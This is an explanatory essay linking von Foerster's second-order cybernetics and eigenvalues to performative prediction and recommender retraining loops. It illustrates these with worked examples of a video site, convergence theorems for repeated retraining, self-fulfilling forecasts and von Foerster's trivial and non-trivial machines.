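# Second-order cybernetics and AI systems that reshape their own inputs

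## The loop between AI and its users, and three ways to study it

A video site recommends clips, its users click on some of them, and every week the site's engineers retrain the recommender on those clicks. The recommender therefore learns from behavior it helped cause. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs affect its later inputs. Much of current AI contains such loops, and researchers have studied them in three ways. Second-order cybernetics, which Heinz von Foerster and others developed in the late 1960s and the 1970s, is a theory of observers who belong to what they observe. Performative prediction is a branch of machine learning about predictions that change the data used to judge them. Recommender research is about the loop in one kind of product, and it uses simulations and experiments on real users.

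### Once around the loop

A recommender system is software that uses records of past behavior to select or rank items for a user. Suppose the video site's recommender contains a model, a formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters. The model takes a viewer's history and a clip as input and outputs a probability that the viewer will click. The site puts the clip with the highest probability at the top of the page.

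Suppose 200 viewers have each watched one home-repair clip. Each then opens a page with two clips, one about repair and one about cooking. Because of the earlier clip, the model gives repair a slightly higher probability, so repair goes on top of all 200 pages. The viewers like the two subjects equally but, as people do, click more on whatever comes first. One in five clicks the top clip, and one in twenty clicks the lower one. The site's log therefore records 40 clicks on repair and 10 on cooking. It contains no data on what the same viewers would have done with the order reversed, because none of them saw that page.

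On Sunday the engineers train the model again. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the recorded examples. The loss might be the squared difference between the predicted probability of a click and what happened (1 for a click, 0 for none), averaged over all the records. On this week's log, the loss is lowest when the model predicts a 20 percent chance of a click for repair and 5 percent for cooking. So next Monday repair goes on top again, this time by a wide margin, which completes the loop. The forecasts come true every week, but the engineers still have no evidence that anyone prefers repair to cooking.

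A randomized experiment, which assigns conditions by chance, would expose the mistake. If the site tosses a coin to order each page, repair will come first on about 100 pages and second on about 100, and the expected count is 25 clicks for each subject.

So far the loop has distorted only the record, but it may also change the viewers. After two months of repair clips, some of them may have bought tools and come to like the subject more. The weekly log would look much the same, with repair clips at the top of the page and viewers clicking on them. To tell a changed taste from a skewed record, the site would need a longer experiment. It would randomly assign viewers to two months of either repair-first pages or pages in a mixed order, then let both groups choose from the same kind of page.

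Language models, the programs behind chat assistants, produce text by predicting the next piece. They can enter the same loop. People publish text they wrote with a model's help, and developers collect published text for the next round of training. Developers also train assistants on users' ratings of their answers. The data differ from clicks, but the steps are the same as at the video site: output, human response, recorded data, retraining, new output.

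### How the observer got into cybernetics

Cybernetics, the science of feedback, is decades older than video recommenders. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named it in a 1948 book about communication and control in animals and machines. Its standard example is the thermostat, a switch with a temperature sensor that turns a heater on when the room gets too cold and off when it gets too warm. The heater also flips the switch by warming the room, though people usually say only that the switch controls the heater. In *Second Order Cybernetics*, a survey of the field by one of its main contributors, Glanville concludes that an observer assigns the roles of "controller" and "controlled".

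Much of the early work took place at the Macy conferences, which ran from 1946 to 1953 and brought engineers and mathematicians together with psychiatrists and anthropologists. Von Foerster, a physicist from Vienna, knew a couple of dozen words of English when he first attended in 1949. The other participants made him editor of the proceedings so that he would learn the language fast. Von Foerster tells this story in *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, an address to family therapists in Paris first published in French in 1991, and in the accompanying interview with Yveline Rey.

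The anthropologist Margaret Mead was another veteran of those meetings. In 1967 (some accounts have 1968) she spoke at the first symposium of the new American Society for Cybernetics. She and her colleagues had hoped for a common language in which many disciplines could work on human problems, but *A quote from Margaret Mead’s 1967 ‘Cybernetics of Cybernetics’* quotes her as saying that "the whole thing fragmented." She proposed that the society look at itself as a system with its own requirements and limits. In the closing lines, which the American Society for Cybernetics (2010) reprints, she asked, "When are we likely to need either death or transformation?" According to Sweeting's *Planning Organizations in Relation to Their Purposes*, she had already raised the idea at an early meeting of a society for general systems theory, where by her own account it had little impact.

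Mead rarely titled her talks. Von Foerster, who was editing this one for print, couldn't reach her because she was away in the field, so he chose a title himself. He called the paper "Cybernetics of Cybernetics" because it had struck him that she spoke about cybernetics in a cybernetic way. Glanville suspects that von Foerster supplied the topic as well. Either way, the phrase owes at least as much to him as to her. Mead wanted a young society to plan itself sensibly, but von Foerster took from her talk the beginnings of a theory of knowledge.

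Von Foerster begins his case for that theory with the rule that scientists should keep the properties of the observer out of their descriptions of what was observed. He thought the rule was nonsense, because observing and describing are themselves properties of the observer, and without them there would be no description. He also argued that because it takes a brain to write a theory of the brain, a complete theory would have to account for its own writing. Likewise, a cybernetician who enters his own field has to account for his own activity there.

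This proves less than von Foerster wanted. Every description needs a describer, but it doesn't follow that every description must mention one. A thermometer's reading depends on its glass and mercury, yet a calibrated thermometer still gives the temperature of the room. The argument is much stronger where observing something changes it, as happens when a site shows viewers clips to find out what they like.

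When Rey asked von Foerster for his shortest definition, he called first-order cybernetics "the cybernetics of observed systems" and second-order cybernetics "the cybernetics of observing systems." Scott (2004), in *Second-order Cybernetics*, dates the distinction to 1974. Von Foerster illustrated it with the idea of purpose. In first-order cybernetics, one can explain a girl's reach for the light switch by her purpose, a lit room, without computing the path of her hand. In second-order cybernetics, one asks why people explain things by purposes at all, and how doing so affects their arguments. Rey wondered whether a third order might follow. Von Foerster thought it would create nothing new, because a concept that applies to itself already forms a closed loop. He saw the definition as a choice between two positions, and he built an ethics on that choice. A person can be an onlooker who watches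 the world go by, or a participant who changes the world, and himself, by acting in it.

*Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, a speech by von Foerster (1979), gives a more practical version, which he took from the British cybernetician Gordon Pask. The observer specifies the system's purpose in a first-order analysis and his own purpose in a second-order analysis. An engineer who makes clicks the recommender's target has given the system a purpose, but the loss function does not record what she and her employer want to achieve by measuring people by their clicks.

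### Three meanings of "second-order"

In AI papers, the term has spread beyond von Foerster's definition. Some authors use it as he did, to mean that the observer is part of the system. Others mean that one controller controls another, and still others that a system adjusts itself. These meanings are easy to confuse, but each can apply without the others. A pollster whose questions shift the opinions she is measuring is part of the system she observes, but she does not control another controller. A timer that lowers a thermostat's setting at night controls another controller, but no one changes the system by observing it. An image classifier that learns from a fixed archive of photographs adjusts itself without changing the photographs.

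*Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers* (Elshatlawy, Rickles and colleagues, 2025) defines second-order cybernetics by the observer's place inside the system. Its example is a neural network, a model made of simple connected units, which updates its connection weights in response to its errors. An ordinary feedback account already covers that, because each error leads to a correction that makes the next error smaller, as in the thermostat. The paper's own sketch of the basic feedback loop allows for an action that changes the system rather than its surroundings.

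Classical cybernetics already covered systems that change their own rules, as the network does and a thermostat does not. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described ultrastability, an arrangement of two loops. A fast loop keeps the important variables within bounds, and a slow one reorganizes the system when they repeatedly go out of bounds. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Ashby's scheme this way and lists it under classical cybernetics, separately from von Foerster's.

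Wang and colleagues want to put AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks with software tools, on a cybernetic footing. On this one topic they pass through all three meanings. They begin with von Foerster's point that observers don't stand outside the systems they study. Then they formalize second-order cybernetics as a regulator R′ which acts on an ordinary regulator R:

R′: H → K(R)

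Here H is the record of R's past performance and K(R) is the set of control laws that R could follow, so R′ uses the record to pick a law. The resulting advice to engineers is to build an agent that monitors its own reasoning, for instance by detecting that it has issued the same action many times in a row. This advice is sensible, but the formula includes neither an observer nor the environment's reaction to regulation, so it leaves out von Foerster's point.

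Wu and Or (2025), in *Towards Open Complex Human—AI Agents Collaboration System for Problem-Solving and Knowledge Management*, propose a design in which a top layer monitors a team of agents and can reconfigure, merge or split them. They describe this as control of control, and also compare the top layer to an observer in the system because it acts on what it monitors. A thermostat also acts on what it monitors, so by that standard it too contains an observer in the system. *The CASE Framework* (2026) also combines observation with control, in a clause that turns observation of the observer into the question of who governs the governor.

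Other authors keep to the original meaning. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025), a history of the field, explains second-order cybernetics as the idea that an observer cannot fully detach from the thing observed. Johnson (2026) works from a similar idea in *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis on testing generative AI. She argues that benchmarks help shape what models appear to be, and that prompting a model intervenes in its behavior rather than neutrally reading it. Of the three meanings, this is the one worth keeping for the video site. The other two describe real and useful devices, but engineers already had both devices and the theory behind them before von Foerster drew his distinction.

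### How much of it was new

Accounts differ on whether the observer meaning was new. In *Second-Order Cybernetics*, an entry on Principia Cybernetica Web, F. Heylighen and C. Joslyn write that after control engineering and computer science became separate disciplines, the remaining cyberneticians felt a need to distinguish themselves from the engineers and may have exaggerated their break with the past. Ashby, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the anthropologist Gregory Bateson had all accepted, openly or by implication, that a model depends on the person who makes it. Von Foerster and Pask had also worked on first-order cybernetics in the 1950s and 1960s. Heylighen and Joslyn therefore see a steady shift in attention toward the observer, with no sharp break between generations.

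The field's own historians concede most of this. Scott reports that von Foerster found the distinction already present in the thinking of the first cyberneticians. Glanville finds it foreshadowed in Ashby's use of the black box, where investigators who cannot look inside a system construct a mechanism of their own that would turn its inputs into its outputs.

Glanville replies that there are two circles, one within the system under study and one between that system and whoever is studying it. Early cybernetics carefully described the first, in which the sensor responds to the room and the room responds to what the sensor sets off. But cyberneticians examined the system as if their examining made no difference to it. Glanville calls this inconsistent, because they granted circularity to everything except their own relation to the subject. Second-order cybernetics puts the observer into a circle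 as well. First-order cybernetics then becomes a special case that is good enough wherever the link between observed and observer is weak, much as Newton's physics is good enough at low speeds.

The objection is historically correct, but the reply still holds, because a difference in where the observer stands doesn't depend on who noticed it first. The comparison with Newton is too strong, however. A physicist can calculate how far off Newton's answer will be at any given speed. Glanville can say that an observer's influence is sometimes small enough to ignore, but he has no comparable way to determine whether that is true for a particular engineer.

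### Two approaches from machine learning

Performative prediction describes this loop in terms of data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives the standard example of a bank that rates an applicant as likely to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay and can cause the default. Other predictions defeat themselves, as when a hospital's forecast that a patient will soon return prompts extra care that keeps the patient at home. Ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known outcomes, assumes that the model's predictions don't change the source of the data. Perdomo and colleagues, who coined the term "performative prediction", instead let the data depend on the model through a function called the distribution map, which expresses mathematically an influence that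 von Foerster described in words. They scored a model by its average loss on the data that its own use produces.

Recommender research is more concrete and less unified. In a typical simulation, the researcher writes rules for artificial users, including how their tastes drift with what they watch, lets a recommender retrain on them for many rounds, and tracks how the variety of their viewing changes. Other studies use platform logs, or experiments that randomly assign real users to different rankings. A simulation can only show the consequences of its rules, and an experiment covers one platform for some weeks, though the effects of interest may take years. The loop a study examines also matters. In Pagan and colleagues' classification, as summarized by Fybish and Susnjak, a model feedback loop arises when earlier decisions determine what data the next model gets, an individual feedback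 loop when those decisions change the person, and an adversarial loop when people adapt to get a better result. The video site can have all three at once if its log holds clicks only on clips it chose to show, its recommendations have led viewers to take up home repair, and uploaders have learned which thumbnails raise a clip's ranking.

### Four tests

A theory of knowledge, a branch of mathematics and a set of experiments are hard to compare directly, so we use four questions about the weekly recommender to compare them.

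An approach should identify the parts of the loop. An analyst of the video site has to distinguish the ranking, the clicks, the log, the loss and the viewers' tastes. She should also include the engineers, who chose clicks as the target and who judge the result. Second-order cybernetics starts with an advantage here because it includes the people who build and measure a system, whom diagrams of the system tend to omit.

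The claim that the observer changes the observed does not specify the conditions under which something happens. It is true of the site every week, so it cannot help anyone predict whether repair clips will still lead the page in March. A proper condition would be more like the following: if the top position quadruples a clip's clicks, as in the example above, then a clip with only a third of its rival's appeal can hold that position indefinitely.

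A theory of the loop should allow measurement. Someone with access to the logs, or permission to run an experiment, should be able to measure something, and some possible results should count against the theory.

One test is whether an approach guides a designer. The site's engineers must choose whether to retrain daily or monthly, whether to order one page in a hundred at random or none, and whether to train on clicks or on what viewers say a week later. An approach passes if it gives them a reason to choose differently.

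## Where repeated retraining settles

The video site's loop settled after a single Sunday, and every later training run produced the same numbers. Other loops take months to settle, alternate between two states, or move further and further from any stable point. Von Foerster called these stable points eigenvalues and developed a theory of what they mean to an observer. Research on performative prediction includes a theorem about when retraining reaches one. Both start by feeding the result of an operation back into the same operation.

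### An operation applied to its own result

Von Foerster, in *Objects*, a talk he gave in Geneva in June 1976 for the 80th birthday of the psychologist Jean Piaget, starts from a creature that moves and senses. What it senses depends on how it moves, which he wrote as s = S(m). How it moves depends on what it senses, m = M(s). Putting the second formula into the first gives s = S(M(s)), in which sensations depend on sensations. He then folded the whole circle into one operation, COORD (for "coordination"), which turns what the creature observes on one occasion into what it observes on the next:

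obs(t+1) = COORD(obs(t))

A fixed point is a value that the operation returns unchanged, so that obs = COORD(obs). Von Foerster called such a value an eigenvalue, from the German *eigen*, "own". He called a behavior that repeats in this way an eigenbehavior.

Von Foerster's simplest example is the operation "divide by two and add one". Starting from 4, it gives 3, then 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125, approaching 2. Starting from 1, the results climb through 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 toward the same number. The operation leaves 2 unchanged, because half of 2 is 1, and adding one gives 2 again. Von Foerster emphasized that when the recursion goes on forever, the starting value drops out of the formula and only the operation remains, so someone who saw only the end of the run could not tell where it began.

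Von Foerster used this to explain what an object is. For example, a small child with a cup would, on his account, reach, feel, adjust her grip and feel again until further handling no longer changed what she expected. "Cup" is her name for the state in which the handling has settled, whereas on the usual account the cup is there first and the child discovers it. He called objects "tokens for stable behaviors". He conceded that he had made the point suggestively and that a rigorous version would take more time and space.

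Another of von Foerster's examples shows that a loop can have a fixed point and never reach it. The operation takes the cosine of a number (in radians), then raises e, about 2.718, to that power. A run that starts from 1.4 continues 1.19, 1.46, 1.12, 1.54, 1.03, 1.68. The swings widen until the run alternates between 2.4452 and 0.4643, because the operation turns each of these values into the other. The fixed point lies between them, at about 1.303, but a run that starts even slightly away from it moves further off. Von Foerster called that point unstable. He also counted the two alternating values as eigenvalues, although strictly they are fixed points of the operation applied twice.

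He used the alternating pair to explain how two people could share an object if objects exist only in each observer's own experience. He proposed that each supposes the other to be an observer like himself, and that they reach an equilibrium when each one's settled behavior produces the other's, as 2.4452 and 0.4643 produce each other.

The starting value can affect where the loop settles. Von Foerster asked which number words make the sentence "This sentence has … letters" true, and found two, thirty-one and thirty-three. Suppose a writer puts in any number, counts the letters, corrects the number and repeats. If she starts with "ten", she counts 25, then 32, and ends at thirty-one. If she starts with "thirty", she counts 28 and ends at thirty-three. The video site's loop also has two fixed points, and an accident in the first week determined which one it reached. If the 200 viewers had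 first watched a cooking clip, cooking would have gone to the top of the page and stayed there, supported by equally convincing clicks.

Rocha (1996), in *Eigenbehavior and Symbols*, objected that von Foerster's endless recursion strictly has no solution, because it has no starting value. He redescribed eigenvalues as attractors of a dynamical system, which are states, or cycles of states, that the system moves toward from many different starting points. He also argued that a system cannot escape its own attractors by running longer, and that something outside it has to change its structure. At the video site, for example, retraining on the site's own log will never lift cooking to the top, but reordering some of the pages by coin toss can.

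### Training as one half of a circle

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, wrote the retraining loop in the terms of machine learning. Let θ (theta) stand for all the parameters of a model. The distribution map D(θ) gives the data that appear once a model with those parameters is in use. If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss of the model on a single record z, the model's performative risk is

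PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over records z from D(θ)

The symbol θ occurs twice on the right, once for the model that makes the predictions and once for the model that caused the data. Engineers who retrain every week ignore the second role. They collect data under the current model, θ(t), and then choose whatever parameters fit those data best:

θ(t+1) = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ(t))

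Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure repeated risk minimization. A model is performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged, which makes it the best fit to the data its own use produces. A stable model is not necessarily the performative optimum, which is the model with the lowest performative risk.

Engineers can test for stability by collecting data under the current model, retraining, and checking whether the model changes. They cannot learn from this test whether a different model would have produced data that was easier for that model to predict. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) therefore compares stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

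Repeated retraining has the same two halves as von Foerster's circle. Training turns data into a model, as M turns sensations into movements, and the distribution map turns that model back into data, as S turns movements into sensations.

Whether repeated retraining settles depends on three numbers. The first is the sensitivity ε (epsilon), which limits how strongly the data react to the model. If the parameters change by some distance, the data change by at most ε times that distance. Perdomo and colleagues measure the change in the data by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the records would have to move to turn one dataset into the other.

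The other two numbers describe the loss, which is shaped like a bowl over the possible parameter values, with the best model at the bottom. The smoothness β (beta) limits how much the bowl's slope can change when the data change. The convexity γ (gamma) is the bowl's smallest upward curvature.

Now change the parameters by one unit. The data move by at most ε, so the slope of the bowl changes by at most βε. In a bowl that curves upward by at least γ, such a change shifts the bottom by at most βε/γ. Retraining therefore takes any two models and returns two that are at most εβ/γ times as far apart. If that factor is less than one, which is to say if

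ε < γ/β

then each round brings all possible histories closer together. Retraining converges to a single stable point from every start, and the remaining distance shrinks by at least the same factor each time.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that every assumption is necessary. Retraining can fail to settle, for example, when the loss has no curvature. In their example, the parameter θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome is y = εθ, and the loss is βyθ. The best θ is −1 for any positive outcome and 1 for any negative outcome. Unless θ starts at exactly zero, retraining flips between the two ends forever, however weakly people react. With a curved loss, a small change in the outcome moves the best θ only a little, but with this flat one it can move θ from one end to the other.

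To illustrate the theorem, they took the records of 18,357 people from a public credit-scoring data set. They then wrote a rule by which applicants alter some financial details, such as their number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk of default. With two alterable details, retraining converged when ε was small and oscillated when it was large. This simulated result holds only for the rule they wrote.

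### Dividing by two and adding one, at the video site

Suppose the video site also forecasts how many clips a viewer will watch in an evening, and queues that many. Viewers would watch one clip anyway, and they also watch half of the queued clips, so a forecast of θ leads them to watch 1 + θ/2 clips on average. The model's only parameter is θ, and the engineers train it on squared error, which is lowest when the forecast equals the average of the data. Each week's new forecast is therefore one plus half the old one.

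This is von Foerster's operation. A site that begins with a forecast of 4 records an average of 3, forecasts 3, records 2.5, and approaches 2. A forecast of 2 is correct because the site queues two clips, and viewers watch one of them plus the one they would have watched anyway. For squared error, β and γ are equal, so the theorem requires ε to be below 1, and here it is one half. The gap halves every week, and after 11 weeks the forecast is within a thousandth of 2. The theorem's general bound guarantees that accuracy after 16 weeks, because it also has to cover less favorable cases.

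Perdomo and colleagues use the same loop, with outcomes of 1 + εθ, in an appendix to show that retraining fails once ε reaches 1. Neither they nor von Foerster, who spoke 44 years earlier, makes the comparison, so it rests only on the arithmetic. The table shows three versions of the loop, each starting from a forecast of 4.

| Average clips watched | Successive forecasts | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|
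| 1 + θ/2 | 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25, … | 2, which retraining approaches |
| 1 + θ | 4, 5, 6, 7, … | none |
| 1 + 1.5θ | 4, 7, 11.5, 18.25, … | −2, which retraining moves away from |

In the last row, viewers watch each queued clip and then half of another. The equation still has a fixed point, but it is minus two clips, which is impossible, and the forecasts grow without limit. If no viewer has time for more than 20 clips, though, the forecasts climb to 20 and stay there, because a forecast of 20 then comes true every night. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that at least one stable point exists when the parameters have a limited range, the loss is convex and continuous, and ε is finite. In the log, a loop that grew until it reached a limit looks just like one that settled on its own.

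The slope also explains von Foerster's alternating example. In a loop with one parameter and squared error, the slope is how far the result moves when the input moves by one unit. At the fixed point 1.303 it is about −1.26, so each round carries the result to the other side of the fixed point and about a quarter farther away. Von Foerster distinguished stable from unstable eigenvalues but gave no rule for telling them apart. In loops like these, an eigenvalue is stable if the slope is between −1 and 1, and unstable if it is outside that range.

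The theorem does not cover the site's ranking of repair and cooking. When the two scores are nearly equal, a tiny change in them reverses the order on the page and swaps the two click rates, a jump that no finite ε can describe. The ranking also has two stable points, while the theorem guarantees exactly one. Retraining still settled in one round, so the theorem's condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. A loop that violates it may still converge, but an engineer has no guarantee that it will.

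### Forecasts that come true

Economists studied this problem long before machine learning researchers did. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because a forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so make itself wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered his argument for prices, and Herbert Simon answered it for elections, where a published poll may draw voters to the leader (a bandwagon effect) or to the trailing candidate (an underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which do not influence events, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction can come true despite its influence.

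Let ŷ be the share of the vote that the pollster forecasts for the candidate, between 0 and 1, and let R(ŷ) be the share the candidate receives after she publishes the forecast. The result cannot be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1. Suppose R is also continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the result jump. As the forecast rises from 0 to 1, the result starts at or above it and ends at or below it, so the two must be equal for at least one forecast, and a pollster who publishes that forecast will be right.

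The 1954 result proves that a correct forecast exists, but a pollster also needs a way to find it. Suppose the underdog effect is so strong that publishing a forecast ŷ produces the result R(ŷ) = 1 − ŷ. A forecast of 50 percent would come true. But a pollster who publishes 60 percent sees a result of 40, and if she then publishes 40, she sees 60. If she keeps setting each forecast to the last result, she will alternate between the two indefinitely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner regard the convergence theorem for retraining as the algorithmic counterpart of the 1954 result, because it gives a condition under which this procedure finds the correct forecast.

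They also point out that the economists studied one public number, such as a price or a vote share, whereas a recommender makes a separate prediction for each person, and those predictions can change people's characteristics as well as the outcome. The economists also assumed that a forecaster whose predictions had no influence could be perfectly accurate. A model with a limited set of parameters usually cannot be, which is one reason a stable model may not be the best one.

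Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, settled most of the questions left open in 1954. He measures accuracy by calibration, which means that events given a 30 percent chance, for example, happen 30 percent of the time. He proved that a forecaster can always achieve calibration efficiently, even within many overlapping groups of people at once and when people react abruptly to forecasts. Abrupt reactions are common. For example, a school may give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, so a small change in the prediction can determine whether a student gets that help.

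The method relies on algorithms for an apparently harder problem, a game in which an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. One such algorithm records its past errors and looks for a forecast at which its errors in similar cases cancel out. Over many rounds, the average error shrinks whatever the opponent does, and a public that reacts to forecasts is no harder to predict than such an opponent. After n rounds, the forecaster keeps all n prediction rules and picks one at random for each new case. Her error falls in proportion to 1/√n. The proof requires that outcomes stay within a fixed range, and that predictions affect the outcome but not the features the predictions are based on.

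Perdomo then showed that forecasts can be accurate in this sense and still predict poorly. For example, suppose an event happens with probability p + 0.01 when the forecast probability p is one half or less, and with probability p − 0.01 when p is more than one half. No single forecast is exactly right. But a forecaster who picks at random between one half and a number just above it is right on average, and no test that varies continuously with the forecast can find more than a negligible discrepancy between her forecasts and the outcomes. Each event then has a probability of about one half, and her average squared error is 0.25, the worst that any forecast can produce here. If she always forecast 0, the event would happen one time in a hundred, and her average squared error would be 0.01.

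So the answer to the 1954 question is favorable but of limited use. Perdomo also proved that, for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, forecasts with this kind of calibration are performatively stable. This result extends stability far beyond the loops with ε below γ/β. But it also means that a model can pass the engineers' test, which is to retrain it and see whether anything changes, while explaining nothing about who does what.

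### Larger models and several companies

The basic theorem assumes one company, full retraining on unlimited data and a bowl-shaped loss. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) reviews how far later work has relaxed these assumptions. The model still converges if engineers take only one step downhill on the loss each round instead of retraining fully, though under a stricter limit on ε. It also converges if they update it after every record, whether they release each update immediately or save several for one release.

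Neural networks are harder to analyze because their loss is non-convex in the parameters. Li and Wai obtained a weaker result for such losses. Retraining approaches a point where small adjustments to the model barely reduce the loss on the current data, but a quite different model might fit those data better.

Mofakhami and colleagues instead measured the distance between two models by how much their predictions differ. Two networks can have very different parameters and make identical predictions, and viewers react only to the predictions. If one measures how sensitive the data are to changes in predictions, the loss has to be bowl-shaped only as a function of the predictions. Squared error meets that requirement for any network.

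Competition can prevent repeated retraining from settling. Piliouras and Yu studied several companies that learn from one shared population, so each company's data depend on everyone's models. Under some conditions the models converge, and under others they move chaotically. Narang and colleagues modeled companies that each have their own customers, who also react to what the other companies do. Under assumptions much like those of the original theorem, a joint stable point exists in this setting and repeated retraining reaches it.

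All these results are for loops with a specified distribution map. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that deployed a series of models to real people and recorded the data each one produced. They think the gap is understandable, since such a record would be expensive, might be unethical, and would cover only the models tried. Each round of retraining also needs a large sample of people who have finished reacting to the latest model. Drivers may adjust to a navigation service within hours, but borrowers can take years to learn what a bank's model rewards. Kehrenberg and colleagues conclude that repeated retraining is a feasible way to find a stable point only where samples are easy to collect, as in a simulation. The theory gives a clear condition for settling, but the number that condition depends on remains unmeasured for almost every real platform.

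### What a fixed point explains

The mathematician Louis Kauffman developed von Foerster's idea further under the name "eigenform". In *Reflexivity and Eigenform* (2009), he writes it as O(A) = A, where O is the observer, treated as an operation, and A is the object that the observer's activity leaves unchanged. He illustrates it with an endless nest of boxes, each inside another. Drawing one more box around the whole nest gives the same nest, so the nest is a fixed point of that operation.

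The argument works for any operation F. If F is nested endlessly, as F(F(F(…))), applying it once more changes nothing. Kauffman concludes that every recursion has a fixed point, adding the word "imaginary" in parentheses. He also gives a proof that doesn't use infinite nesting. It assumes a domain in which every member can act on every member, including itself. For any operation F, we can then define a member G by the rule Gx = F(xx). When G acts on itself, this rule gives GG = F(GG), so GG is a fixed point of F.

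Both arguments work by adding new things to the domain, such as an infinite nest that nobody can draw or objects that, unlike numbers, act on themselves. Von Foerster's appendix includes an operation with no fixed point in the ordinary sense. No number makes "This sentence is composed of … letters" true, and a writer who starts with "thirty-nine" and keeps correcting it will alternate between that and "forty-one" forever. Kauffman similarly takes the solution of "x = not x" to be an oscillation between true and false, like a doorbell's buzzer. In *Eigenform*, the abstract of a conference talk, Kauffman (2007) calls it "enlightening and frustrating" that every recursion has a fixed point at the abstract level, because that fixed point may lie outside the original system.

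For anyone who runs a recommender, solving for a fixed point can be more frustrating than enlightening, because repeated retraining may never reach it. Kauffman works through the clip queue's equation as x = 1 + ax. The solution is 2 when a = 1/2 and −1 when a = 2, although the sum from which he derives the equation in the second case, 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 and so on, grows forever. He advises taking infinity "with a grain of salt". If a site's viewers watched two clips for every clip in the queue, it would also have a fixed point at −1, but its forecasts would roughly double every week.

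If every loop has a fixed point, then saying that a platform and its users have an eigenbehavior in this sense rules nothing out, and can't distinguish a site that settles from one that runs away. The convergence theorem gives a testable prediction. If ε is half of γ/β, the distance to the stable point must at least halve in every round, and if it doesn't, one of the theorem's assumptions is false.

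A defender of von Foerster can answer that he was asking what an observer may conclude from the fact that something remains stable, not trying to forecast. Suppose the clip queue has run for months, each new sample shows the average viewer watching two clips a night, and retraining changes nothing. The engineers report that their users want two clips a night, but viewers watch one of those clips only because of the queue. The average would have settled at 1.33 if viewers had watched a quarter of what the site queued instead of half, and it would have been 1 with no queue. In von Foerster's terms, "the two-clip user" is a token for a settled exchange between the site and its viewers, and the engineers have mistaken it for a trait the viewers had independently of the site. *Thinking in Eigenbehaviors as a Transdisciplinary Approach* extends this to everything people call reality, which its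 abstract describes as possibly an ensemble of eigenforms that arise in interaction.

The answer holds up for the engineers, who are observers whose instrument helped produce the reading, a fact that a loss function does not represent. But performative prediction does address the issue. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, by which a platform discovers what people like, from steering, by which it pushes their consumption toward something that suits its objectives. The distribution map also makes it possible to work out how much of the two clips is due to the queue, which von Foerster's account cannot do.

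His claim is also too broad to capture the difference that the engineers missed. It covers every object, including stable things in the site's log, such as the viewers' years of birth, that would be the same under any queue. If the year of birth and the two-clip habit are both tokens for stable behavior, the word "token" does not distinguish them. Kauffman comes closer with the example of a brick wall, which is solid to a person because of what a person can do, and transparent to a neutrino, a particle that passes through almost all matter. In an introductory essay, also titled *Eigenform*, Kauffman adds that the idea does not deny an underlying reality from which objects come. The wall stops anyone with a human body, whereas the two-clip habit depends on a setting that the site could change this afternoon.

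The engineers would have to change the queue to find out which kind of thing they have recorded, because many different loops could produce the same settled number, including one in which viewers want two clips and ignore the queue. In the example, viewing falls from two clips to one when they switch the queue off. This assumes that a year of queues has not changed the viewers.

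## People who carry past exposure forward

If the engineers switch the queue off after a year, viewing may not fall to one clip that night, because some viewers will have got used to a second clip and will look for one. What they watch then depends on what the site used to show them as well as what it shows them now. The distribution map D(θ) cannot represent this, because it assigns one set of data to each model, regardless of which models the site ran before.

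### Machines with a past

The distribution map treats the public as a trivial machine, a term von Foerster used in *For Niklas Luhmann* (1993), a lecture to sociologists. By "machine" he meant any rule that turns inputs into outputs. A trivial machine always gives the same output for the same input. If it adds 2, it will turn 5 into 7 no matter how much time has passed. A non-trivial machine has an internal state that affects its output, and its own operations change that state, so it may turn 5 into 7 today and into 11 tomorrow.

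Von Foerster's example of a trivial machine turns A into B, B into C, C into D, and D into A. Since each of the four inputs can have any of four outputs, there are 4^4 = 256 trivial machines of this size. An investigator can identify any of them in four trials, one for each letter.

For non-trivial machines he gave the formula n^(nz), where n is the number of symbols and z is the number of internal states. He allowed one state for each trivial machine the device could temporarily behave like, so four symbols give 256 states. The formula yields 4^1024, or 2^2048, which is about 10^616 (he rounded it to 10^620). It counts only output tables, which list what the machine puts out for each state and input. A full description also needs a table of which state comes next, and there are 2^8192 possible tables of this kind.

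He also told a story about Ashby, who gave some graduate students a small machine with four inputs, four outputs and four internal states. They worked on it all night. The next day Ashby told them to forget it, because there were 10^126 possibilities. But the formula gives only about 4 billion for such a machine, or about 2 × 10^19 if the next-state tables are counted as well.

The printed lecture lists non-trivial machines as "analytically determinable", meaning an outsider can work out their rule by testing them. This must be a slip, because von Foerster's argument depends on the opposite. He calculated that a machine able to switch among 24 rearrangements of the letters has 6.3 × 10^57 possible versions. Checking them all at one per microsecond would take far longer than the age of the universe.

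But an investigator doesn't have to check the possible machines one at a time. Four trials are enough for the 256 trivial machines because each answer rules out three quarters of those that remain. The more serious obstacle is that a trial can change the machine. Once the investigator has put in an A, he can't find out what a B would have done in the same state unless he can reset the machine or has a second copy. The video site has this problem with every viewer. If it puts repair videos at the top of her page on Monday, it can't find out on Tuesday how she would have responded to cooking videos instead, because Monday's page may have changed her. Experimenters can come closest to having copies by randomly assigning viewers to groups.

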